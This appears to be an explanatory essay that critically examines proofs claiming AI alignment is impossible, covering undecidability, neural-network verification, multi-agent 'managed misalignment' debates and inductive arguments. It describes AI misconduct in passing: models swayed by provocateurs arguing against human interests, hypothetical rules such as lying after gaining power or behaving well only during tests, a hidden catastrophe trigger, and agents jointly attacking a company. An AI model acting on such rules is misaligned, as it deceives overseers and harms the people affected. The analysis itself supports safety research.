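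Alignment depends on whether a system's behaviour serves the intended objective. Someone playing against a strong chess program can't predict its moves, or they would play just as well. They can still predict that it will win, because they know its moves are chosen to win.

Chess endgames are an even clearer example. Computers have built tables of the best possible result from every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its moves in these tables never throws away a win, so it meets its objective perfectly, although some wins take more than 500 moves and even grandmasters can't follow the reasons for many of those moves.

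Winning at chess is an unusually well-defined objective, and nobody could compile a similar table for everything people want from a general assistant. An ordinary chess program's reputation is also based on past games, which don't rule out an occasional loss. So chess gives little reason to expect perfect alignment elsewhere, but it does show that a system's actions can be right even when people can't predict them.

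The last step of the argument contains a similar mistake about controls. Unprovable truths in the larger framework would matter only if a control had to answer every question about the system before it could work. But a speed limiter on a van works without predicting where the driver will go.

King's College London says the result shows that a sufficiently powerful AI system will inevitably explore behaviours that people didn't predict or plan for. That may be true, but people often want this. A scientist using an AI system to look for new drugs hopes it will find some she hadn't thought of.

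Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues distinguish unpredictability from bad values in their preprint. They write that language models can't develop the independent thought and values that could lead to "significant misalignment with human values". They also think that AI systems are unlikely to develop ambitions to harm people, and that the main danger is human misuse. A system could therefore be "misaligned" in the sense they call mathematically inevitable without having any significant conflict with human values.

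### The debates

The experiments test how easily language models change one another's positions. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues held ten debates on ethical questions, including universal basic income, factory farming, euthanasia and free speech. They ran the debates once with models they class as proprietary and once with open models, which anyone can download. The preprint's plan lists GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LLaMA and Grok in the proprietary group, and the results also mention Gemini and Mistral.

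According to the supplement, some models had assigned roles, such as putting humans first, balancing ecology against the economy, or maximising efficiency. Models took turns commenting and could see the last ten comments. Each debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or when the models began to repeat themselves. The analysis covers 1,029 comments.

Each group also had "red agents", whose job was to provoke the others. In the proprietary group, the red agent was a human expert in AI ethics, who might, for example, question the intrinsic value of human life. In the open group, the red agents were two language models. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against human-centred values, and TinyLlama proposed extreme measures such as government by AI to protect the environment. The protocol scheduled provocations at 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the way through each debate, but the sentiment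 analysis marks the disruptions at 13 and 45 per cent for the human and at 2, 10 and 13 per cent for the models.

| Measure | Proprietary group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two language models |
| Largest number of distinct clusters of meaning | 5 | More than 12 |
| Change in meaning between consecutive comments, from 0 to 1 | Mostly below 0.4 | Up to 1.0 |
| Opinion changes credited to provocateurs, per model and topic | 1–2 | Up to 3–5 |
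| Agreements minus disagreements | 123 | 90 |

To detect changes of opinion, the supplement defines an Opinion Stability Index:

stability = 0.4 × meaning + 0.3 × complexity + 0.3 × tone

The meaning score is higher when a comment is closer in meaning to the recent conversation, and the other two scores are higher when the complexity and emotional tone of the text have changed less since the previous comment. A drop in the index below a threshold counts as an opinion change. The threshold is the topic's median minus half the distance between its lower and upper quartiles, and it always stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

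This index is a poor measure of opinion. A model can score as unstable for keeping its view while the conversation moves on, or as stable for echoing the last speaker. Saying the same thing in a more cheerful tone also lowers the score. If the scores are spread symmetrically and the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 don't apply, the threshold is the lower quartile, so about a quarter of comments fall below it however steady the debate is.

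Two more scores determine whether a provocateur gets credit for a change. One measures the delayed correlation between the provocateur's shifts in meaning and the other model's changes in stability. The other gives equal weight to how close two comments are in time and in meaning, and the provocateur gets credit if the result is above 0.6. In a debate of 50 comments, a comment right next to the provocateur's passes this test if its similarity in meaning is above about 0.4. Two comments on the same question could easily be that similar without either influencing the other. The time window also covers comments both before and after the change, so a provocation can get credit for a change that came before it.

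The comparison between open and proprietary models has problems too. The open group had two artificial provocateurs and the proprietary group had one human, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that this probably explains some of the difference. The open group also included models built for programming or mathematics, such as CodeLlama and WizardMath, whose wide range of comments on euthanasia may reflect confusion more than independent views. LLaMA counts as proprietary in the results, although Meta lets people download it and the supplement lists a version of it among the open models. OpenChat and Mistral-OpenOrca appear in the results but not in that list.

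The models are also from an older generation. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and their developers have since replaced both several times. Newer work suggests the general problem hasn't gone away. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) found that agents built on language models are typically much more sensitive than people to ordinary cues in how someone presents a choice. The most advanced reasoning models reduced this effect only partly, and at a substantial cost.

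No set of debates could confirm or refute the theorem that no algorithm can classify every possible agent. Twenty short conversations cover only some agents, for a limited time. Even if every model had constantly changed position, that would have been evidence only about those models under those prompts. The debates do suggest that developers had some success in steering their models. The proprietary models mostly kept to their positions under provocation, which the paper attributes to "robust guardrails", the restrictions that developers build in. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that attempts to enforce uniform alignment are futile.

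### Managed misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose giving up on aligning every system and instead maintaining an ecosystem of AI agents with different objectives. They call this "managed misalignment" or "agentic neurodivergence". No agent would dominate, and if one became harmful, people could work with other agents to counteract it.

The mathematical support for this is a claim that the probability that all the agents become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, "assuming orthogonal objectives". The supplement doesn't derive this, but the obvious calculation is that if each of n agents becomes harmful with probability p, independently of the others, all of them do with probability pⁿ. With five agents and a one-in-ten chance for each, this is one in 100,000.

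The calculation depends on the agents failing independently, which different objectives don't guarantee. An agent trying to cure diseases and one trying to make money might both benefit from taking over the same computers. They might also share a flaw from their training. If some common cause has a one-in-a-hundred chance of turning every agent harmful, the probability that they all fail together is at least one in a hundred, however many agents there are.

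The paper itself gives reasons to doubt that the agents are independent. The supplement suggests that the proprietary models may resemble one another because of shared biases in their training data. Real agents can also fail together. In July 2026, according to the evaluation organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the same attack on the company Hugging Face. Most importantly, the agents cannot be independent if the remedy is to work, because the well-behaved ones are supposed to correct the rest by influencing them.

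Joint failure may also be the wrong thing to worry about. With the same one-in-ten chance per agent, the probability that *at least one* becomes harmful is 41 per cent for five agents and 88 per cent for twenty. More agents make the system safer only if the others can reliably stop the harmful one. The paper describes a simulated world with resources and conflicts, but its results come from the debates, where no agent tried to do damage that others had to prevent.

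Influence in the open debates mostly pushed models towards misalignment. Qwen and Dolphin-Phi often agreed with provocateurs who had instructions to argue against human interests. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see this openness to influence as a source of resilience, but it could also let one bad agent corrupt the others. King's College London says that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. The debates didn't test this, because the human provocateur tried to push the models away from accepted values and never tried to correct a misaligned one.

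The remedy also conflicts with the claim that steering is impossible, because a theorem that ruled out steering an AI system would also rule out steering by other AI systems. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that the same uncomputability "ensures intra-AI alignment", meaning that humans or friendly AI systems can counteract harmful ones. But the fact that no algorithm can answer a question doesn't ensure that such efforts will succeed.

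Proponents of an ecosystem of AI agents reject central coordination because a coordinator would be another uncontrollable agent. The same reasoning applies to the ecosystem, because a single program can simulate many programs that exchange messages. If general intelligence makes one agent impossible to align, it also makes a community of such agents impossible to align.

The contradiction disappears if we read the theorem as excluding only guaranteed control. It would then allow the "soft controllability" that the paper mentions, where influence usually works but sometimes fails. But developers could influence a single agent in the same way, so the theorem would give no reason to prefer many agents to one. Diversity might still be a good idea, for the same reasons that engineers install backup systems of different designs, but the case for it would have to come from evidence that AI agents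 can stop one another from doing harm.

### The argument from autonomy

A related argument starts from the purpose of general intelligence rather than from computability theory. A system that can handle unfamiliar situations has to explore, adapt and set some goals for itself, and these abilities might make its behaviour diverge from what people want. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, which summarises a 2025 journal paper, calls such divergence "a logical consequence" of the properties that make open-ended intelligence possible. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, argued that, under "some natural assumptions", developing systems will be able to form their own intentions.

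Being able to form different goals does not mean a system will form them. *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is more cautious, concluding only that a runaway general intelligence "cannot be excluded". This is a reason for concern, but it does not prove the existence claim.

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that there is a trade-off between usefulness and safety, which rules out perfect alignment "even in principle". He distinguishes the attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, from those that make it perform well, such as autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter would need all the performance attributes to be useful, and that they would also enable it to deceive, disobey and cause harm.

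The argument is again weak where it moves from what an agent can do to what it will do. Surgeons have the knowledge and opportunity to kill patients, but many never do so deliberately. Minai is right that nobody can make a capable agent safe by making it incapable of harm, but perfect alignment requires only that the agent never acts against the intended objective.

Autonomy can also be limited to the choice of means. Minai himself allows that a person might set the final goal while the agent works out the steps towards it, as a chess program chooses its own moves. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) summarises, holds, with some caveats, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. If so, greater intelligence doesn't by itself push a system towards or away from human goals.

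The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute the way people use this thesis. They argue that general intelligence includes abilities, such as ethical reflection, that go beyond finding means to a given end. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) replies that every aspect of intelligence seems to serve some goal or other. Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their view doesn't support the argument from autonomy, because they think an AI system able to reflect in this way would be *less* likely to turn the world into paperclips.

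Minai's argument depends partly on his definition of general intelligence. He defines it as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment, and explains that the agent does this "on its own behalf". An agent that acted only on other people's behalf would then not count as generally intelligent, however capable it was. The definition in *What General Intelligence Requires* has no such condition, so a system that could learn any task and used its abilities entirely for others would qualify.

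Minai's evidence comes from humans and other animals, which are never perfectly well behaved even after long training. He proposes "bounded alignment" as a realistic goal, meaning that an agent behaves in ways almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. But animals may be a poor guide to AI, because evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce, and Minai himself expects artificial agents to be radically unlike them. He assumes that any generally intelligent agent will have basic drives, especially self-preservation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assume instead that AI has no innate need to survive or seek resources, and they still conclude that perfect alignment is impossible.

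## Do the proofs apply to real computers with finite memory and time?

The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern machines with unlimited memory and time. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues apply results of this kind to any "sufficiently expressive" AI system. But every computer that has ever run an AI system had a fixed amount of memory, and the halting problem is solvable for such machines.

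### Machines that run out of states

A computer with M bits of memory, counting everything it stores, can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. Without further input, each state determines the next, so if the computer returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. After 2ᴹ steps it must have either stopped or repeated a state, so an algorithm can find out whether it ever stops by running it for that many steps.

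Computers that take inputs, including random numbers, need a longer search. The algorithm lists every state the computer could reach from its starting state on any input, then every state it could reach from those, and so on until there are no new ones. As long as we can recognise a forbidden output, the search will determine whether the computer can ever produce one. The same algorithm works for every finite machine, so the decision claim is false for finite machines and rules that forbid recognisable outputs.

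Turing's proof doesn't carry over to computers with finite memory because the program that produces its contradiction has to run the checker inside itself. A checker for all machines with M bits of memory needs more than M bits, so none of those machines can run it.

Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which in turn needs an even larger one to check it. This exaggerates the memory required. For a computer without inputs, the checker needs little more than a copy of the computer's memory and a counter of the same size, or about twice the memory. The main obstacle is time, because the checker may have to step through every possible state, and a device with just 34 bytes of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰).

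### Are language models Turing-complete?

A language model reads text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its context window limits how many tokens it can read at once, and it stores numbers with a fixed number of digits. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its window holds 100,000 of them, the number of different full windows is 1 followed by 500,000 zeros. Because that number is finite, a model with frozen parameters is in principle an enormous lookup table, and it isn't Turing-complete in the strict sense. Letting the model save files and read them back gives it more memory, but the total is still finite.

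Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) places transformers in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that count their inputs. A transformer therefore cannot do some tasks in a single pass, however many parameters it has.

A model can compute more by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, because each new token adds another pass through the network. Theorists idealise this process to make a transformer Turing-complete. They set no limit on how much text the model can write and reread, and they usually let the precision of its numbers grow with the length of the text.

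Whether verification is decidable depends on the details of the idealisation. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a proof that it is undecidable for transformers with the usual "softmax" attention if their precision is finite but has no upper limit. The paper studies a simpler kind, in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text. An algorithm can decide whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts, of any length. In the worst case, the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the transformers.

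Undecidability theorems don't strictly apply to any deployed model, because real computers have finite memory. Computer scientists still have good reason to treat a laptop as a Turing machine, since nobody will ever search through all its states. For real systems, it is more useful to ask how much time and memory checking them takes.

### Building systems that must stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of the 2024 preprint, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers start with a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, instead of using arbitrary models. For example, someone who starts with 2 and 4 and uses only addition can make infinitely many numbers, all certain to be even. In the same way, the proposal would yield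 an infinite family of AI systems, each proven to have the desired property.

Engineers can design some AI systems so that they always halt. A feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers once, performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, and so does a stack of such networks. If the input has L bits, a computer could in principle check the network's output for all 2ᴸ inputs.

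The check requires a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues point out that engineers who have a judge can run it on each output as the system produces it, instead of checking all the inputs. If they replace any output the judge rejects with a default that it accepts, the combined system always satisfies the judge.

This construction is valid and shows that perfect alignment is possible for any objective that a judge can capture exactly, provided that an acceptable default is available for every input. Both conditions are hard to meet. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. The default can also be as hard to find as the answer. "I don't know" is easy to produce, but a judge that accepts only a correct diagnosis for every patient will reject it.

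Alignment is also harder than halting to preserve when programs are combined. Suppose one program lists the patients who will be in hospital next week, and another publishes whatever list it receives. Each may be harmless alone, but together they let burglars find empty houses. Melo and colleagues notice a similar problem with agents, which call a language model in a loop. A judge that approves each output separately does not guarantee that the whole sequence is aligned.

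The loop might also keep an agent from halting. A language model might never produce the token that ends its text, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of tokens, but an agent can call the model again. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. They want a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which they call tractable, rather than 2 to the power of a million, the number of states of a machine with one megabit of memory. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. That is ample time for running an agent once, but a run of that length for each possible input would be infeasible.

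According to the preprint, halting makes alignment decidable for these systems, but a system that always halts can still be misaligned. The word "resolve" in the published title suggests a stronger result.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt doesn't help. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the cables that join them. First-order sentences describe such structures using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not", as in "every computer has a cable to some other computer".

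The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine T, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of T, from its starting position until it stops. The objects are moments and tape cells, and the sentence states that each moment follows from the last by T's rules. A run that stops takes finitely many steps and uses finitely many cells, so some finite structure fits the description exactly when T stops. The sentence's negation, "this is not a complete run of T", is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when T never stops.

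Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct if it means that no algorithm can do so for every safety property and system. But "all finite configurations" includes machines of every size, so the result still depends on memory having no upper limit. If we set a limit, such as a billion bits, only finitely many different structures remain, and an algorithm can in principle check each of them.

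A deployed AI system runs on one fixed finite structure, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check such a structure. His argument about the wider guarantee is separate and depends on self-modification. Melo and colleagues proposed designing particular machines with a stated limit, not certifying every possible machine.

People can prove that many individual sentences are true in every finite structure. In any finite group of people of different heights, for example, someone is the tallest. Programmers similarly prove that a sorting routine works on lists of every length.

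Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube). He writes that, if the classes P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. That doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

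He uses chess as an example. It has about 10⁴⁴ positions, which is a finite number but too many to search. The theory behind the comparison describes how the difficulty grows as the board gets larger, so we can't use it to determine how hard the game is on an ordinary board. Solving a game also doesn't always require searching every position. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and their proof examined only a tiny fraction of them.

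### The cost of checking a neural network

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and passes the sum along. Otherwise it is "off" and passes along zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether its output stays within given limits. The difficulty is that the number of possible on/off patterns doubles with every unit.

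A network with two inputs and one layer of ten ReLU units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of units being on or off, but at most 56 of these on/off patterns can occur. If we draw the two inputs as the axes of a graph, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and ten lines divide the graph into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, with one pattern in each. With ten inputs instead of two, all 1,024 patterns can occur.

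In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result Großmann cites as a limit on verifying alignment. A yes-or-no question is in NP if we can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. "Does any input make this network break a given rule?" is in NP because the evidence is an input, which we can check by running the network on it. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that answers them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

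The problem is hard because ReLU units can carry out logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that receives a + b − 1 outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "a and b". Other small combinations give "or" and "not". Deciding whether any input makes such a network output 1 can therefore be as hard as deciding whether a long logical formula can ever be true, which was the first problem proved NP-complete.

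This result limits what one algorithm can do quickly on all networks as they get larger. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to check. A network with a trillion units whose final weights are all zero always outputs zero, which is easy to verify. Katz and colleagues checked networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The researchers could still prove several safety properties of these networks because their method ruled out huge groups of patterns at once.

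### What verification tools can handle

An annual competition tests what such methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which tested tools on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

| Network | Parameters | Typical property to check |
|---|---|---|
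| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Outputs stay within limits for a range of inputs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when colour values shift by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

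Researchers, including some of the competing teams, proposed the problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 and a timeout scores zero, so the scoring favors giving no answer over guessing.

The leading tools work out upper and lower bounds for each unit over the whole range of inputs. If x lies between 0 and 1, for instance, a unit that receives 2x + 1 gets at least 1 and is always on, so the tool has only one case to consider for that unit. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. Small changes to an image may leave most units fixed on or off, so even a very large network can be manageable.

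Transformers are more difficult for these tools. The designers of the vision-transformer problems deliberately cut the models down to two or three layers, and the models label only about 60 per cent of images correctly. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* describes transformers as still "largely out of reach" of the tools. Large language models are much larger than these test models and can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

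The properties are also narrow. A proof that a picture of a cat keeps its label when the colours shift slightly covers only tiny changes to one input, while alignment concerns every situation the system can encounter. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on this in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

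With current tools, nobody can use these methods to certify that a large language model is aligned. The hardness theorems suggest that no tool will work quickly on every network, but they don't rule out building a capable system that is easy to check.

### The Alignment Trap

Jasper Yao argues in *The Alignment Trap* that alignment is impossible in practice because checking it takes too much computation. He proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions where a "no" is easy to confirm. His proof turns any logical formula with m variables, each true or false, into a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values, and checking that is known to be coNP-complete.

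Yao says the result also covers systems that are allowed a small error rate. If the formula ever fails, it fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs, so the system's error rate is either zero or at least 1 in 2ᵐ. Checking that a system stays within any tolerance below 1 in 2ᵐ is therefore as hard as checking that it is perfect. This range of tolerances shrinks as systems become more complex, but Yao claims that it includes one error in a billion, his standard for high-stakes systems, for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below 1 in 2ᵐ only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can easily try all 2²⁹ inputs, about 537 million. For larger systems, where trying every input becomes impractical, the proof doesn't cover that tolerance.

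He also defends the use of worst-case results, arguing that a powerful AI system seeks out edge cases and so turns every deployment into a worst-case scenario. But hard inputs are different from systems that are hard to check. Verifying any system already means considering its worst inputs. The theorem shows that some systems take very long to verify, and being good at finding edge cases doesn't make a system one of them.

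Somebody could deliberately build a system that is hard to check, and Yao gives an example. His system uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input, and causes a catastrophe when the bit is 1. He claims that discovering the danger would take exponential work. But the bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so ten random tests in a sealed environment would expose the system with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. A system that caused a catastrophe only when given one secret password would be a much better example.

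### Are safe systems too rare to find?

Yao's other main argument is that safe systems are extremely rare. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 possible combinations, so a system that gives a yes-or-no answer to each combination can behave in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different ways. If only one of these is safe, the safe fraction is one in 65,536. With ten inputs, it is about one in 10³⁰⁸.

Relaxing the extreme assumption that only one way of behaving is safe doesn't help much. Suppose there are 1,024 situations, and nine out of ten possible actions are acceptable in each. A system that chose its actions at random would have about a one in 10⁴⁷ chance of acting acceptably in all of them.

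Yao is right that safe behaviour is rare among all possible behaviours, but competent behaviour of any kind is rare too. There are 100 ways to pick two digits to add, and the sum can be any of the 19 whole numbers from 0 to 18. A table of answers filled in at random from those numbers would be completely correct about once in 10¹²⁸ attempts, yet people build calculators that get every sum right. Training likewise finds parameter settings that let a network write grammatical English, even though such settings must be extremely rare.

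Yao makes a stronger version of the claim for networks whose parameters can be any real numbers. He argues that the parameter settings that are safe by some fixed margin have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume, as a line takes up no area on a page. His proof starts from a safe network and changes its parameters slightly to push the margin below the required level. This works only if the network was exactly at that level. Yao states in the proof that the margin changes continuously, so if a network's margin is above the required level, every sufficiently small change leaves it safe. The safe networks around it therefore take up positive volume.

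His own experiment also suggests this. He generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below his 1 per cent threshold. If such policies took up no volume, he should have found none. He also offers a general theorem to extend measure-zero results from perfect safety to any tolerance for error. But its proof treats the policies with at most 1 per cent error as a subset of those that meet a stricter limit, when the reverse is true.

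A real computer can find parameter settings even if they belong to a set of measure zero. It can store only finitely many settings, and any finite set of points has measure zero, so every network ever trained belongs to such a set.

Yao then argues that training would almost certainly miss the safe set, because a typical path through a space of many dimensions doesn't touch a very thin set. He takes the thinness as an axiom. But even if the set is that thin, training doesn't follow a typical path, since each step moves towards lower error. A ball rolling into a round bowl ends up at the lowest point from almost any starting place, even though that point takes up no area and a path drawn at random would miss it.

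Rarity does matter if the training signal doesn't distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe. Suppose a system must give the right yes-or-no answer in 1,024 situations, and training covers 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to answer the remaining 24. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but only one is right in every situation. If each were equally likely to result from training, the chance of perfect alignment would be 1 in 17 million. They aren't equally likely, because networks carry over patterns from training cases to new ones. But they may carry over the wrong pattern, and we can't work out how often that happens by counting the possible behaviours.

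## Can tests establish what objective a model has learned?

Neither training data nor tests determine how a system will behave in situations they don't cover. The philosopher Marcus Arvan concludes from this, in his Scientific American essay *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, that aligning large language models is "a fool's errand". The essay summarises a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*.

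### Honest until midnight

Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Until that moment the two rules produce the same answers, so no earlier test could show which one the model had learned. The date has since passed, but anyone can write the same rule with a later date. The general argument has four steps:

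1. People can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations.
2. Researchers can observe it in only a finite number of them.
3. For every aligned rule that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned rules fit them too.
4. So the observations can never reliably show that the model has learned an aligned rule.

Arvan applies the same reasoning to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because researchers can also observe these processes in only a limited number of situations. He also points out that safety researchers have not tested how a language model would behave with real control over critical infrastructure.

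He calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large". It is in fact finite, but so large that the argument hardly suffers.

The argument supports the claim that we can't certify a model as aligned, but only when the evidence comes from observation. It doesn't support the claim that an aligned model can't exist, because "Tell humans the truth" is one of the rules that fit the data, and a model that had learned it would stay honest forever. It also doesn't rule out a reliable method of building such models.

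Philosophers knew this problem before language models existed. In 1955 Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after it. Saul Kripke later imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now answers that 68 plus 57 is 125. Nothing in their past sums shows that by "plus" they meant addition rather than "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this to language models, which also learn from a finite record of how people have used words. Kripke went further than Goodman by asking whether there is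 any fact about which rule the person meant. Alignment doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what a system does, and a network's parameters determine its response to "68 plus 57" even if nobody has tested it on that sum.

### Gravity, colleagues and simple rules

Everything people have observed about gravity fits the theory that it will stop working in 2030. *Do Infinite Alternatives Make AI Alignment Impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, compares this to the problem of inferring a model's objective from tests. People present a similar problem, since a colleague who has been honest for thirty years might be following the rule "be honest until somebody offers me a million pounds".

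Arvan accepts part of the comparison. He thinks society can get adequate behaviour from AI only in the way it does from people, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But the only evidence that deterrence works is that it has worked before. If no finite record could support a prediction about an AI system, nobody could predict that deterrence would work on it either.

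The argument shows that observation never gives certainty, which is true of everything people learn from experience, but it doesn't show that all predictions are equally unreliable. There are still reasons to trust predictions about gravity or people more than predictions about a new AI model. Gravity has a long record, and people are similar enough that we can learn about one from experience with others. A new model has a short record, and controlling a power grid would be a new kind of situation for it.

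Scientists usually prefer "gravity always works" to "gravity works until 2030" because it is simpler. This preference also answers a further claim in Arvan's journal paper, that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because so many more misaligned rules fit the data. If simpler rules are more probable, the misaligned rules can have a small total probability even if there are infinitely many of them.

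Suppose that before testing a model we assign a 90 per cent probability to the rule "always honest". We divide the other 10 per cent among infinitely many rules under which the model first lies in month 1, month 2, month 3 and so on, giving the first rule 5 per cent and each later rule half as much as the one before. Ten honest months rule out the first ten. Infinitely many remain, but their combined probability has fallen to about one in 9,200. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments that rely on counting possibilities to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because so few possible proteins work.

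However, the 90 per cent was an assumption that the tests did not justify. According to the LessWrong question, simplicity may also be a worse guide to language models than to nature, because learning algorithms can have complex and unintended effects. Even if models do learn the simplest rule, it may not be the aligned one. "Give answers that people rate highly" might be easier to learn than "tell the truth", and the two rules give the same answers wherever the raters know the facts. "Behave well during tests" is also fairly simple, because it requires only some way of recognising a test and no arbitrary date.

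### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) proves a "trilemma" about verifiers. No verifier can at once be sound (it passes no misaligned system), complete (it rejects no aligned system) and tractable (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters). Any two of these properties are possible together.

| Property given up | Example | Result |
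|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A solver that works through every case in a network | Correct verdicts that can take exponential time |
| Completeness | A tool that calculates limits on a network's output over a restricted range of inputs | No certificate outside that range |
| Soundness | Passing every system that scores well enough on a benchmark | Some misaligned systems pass |

Agarwal derives the trilemma from two theorems. One relies on Rice's theorem and on the difficulty of verifying neural networks. The other, which she calls the statistical barrier, is closer to Arvan's argument. A tractable verifier has time for only a finite number of queries, and two systems can agree on all of them while only one is aligned. The verifier must give both systems the same verdict, so it is either unsound because it passes the misaligned one or incomplete because it rejects the aligned one.

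Her example is a family of simple systems whose only parameter is a cut-off. Each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above its cut-off and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so its cut-off must be no higher than 0.05. An aligned system with a cut-off of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a cut-off of 0.06 give different answers only to inputs above 0.04 and no higher than 0.06, so a verifier that never queries that range can't tell them apart.

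Agarwal also calculates how wide a range of aligned systems a sound verifier must reject. If it makes n queries, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the pass mark is in the middle of that gap, systems in the gap with cut-offs below the pass mark are aligned and those with cut-offs above it are not. They all answer every query in the same way, so a sound verifier has to reject them all, including aligned systems whose cut-offs span at least 1/(2(n + 1)). For example, with nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a pass mark of 0.05, it has to reject every aligned system.

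This calculation fixes the queries before choosing the pass mark. A verifier that knows the pass mark is 0.05 can do much better by querying that point. If the system answers 1, its cut-off is below 0.05 and it is aligned. If it answers 0, the verifier rejects it. The only aligned system this query wrongly rejects is the one with a cut-off of exactly 0.05.

A verifier that can read the parameter doesn't need any queries. It passes the system if the cut-off is at most 0.05. This single comparison is sound, complete and tractable, so the trilemma is false for the family of systems that Agarwal uses to illustrate it.

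The proof fails here because it assumes that systems with the same answers must receive the same verdict, which is true only if the verifier uses nothing but the answers. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input. She also claims that no amount of computing power could distinguish the 0.04 system from the 0.06 system without a query between those two values.

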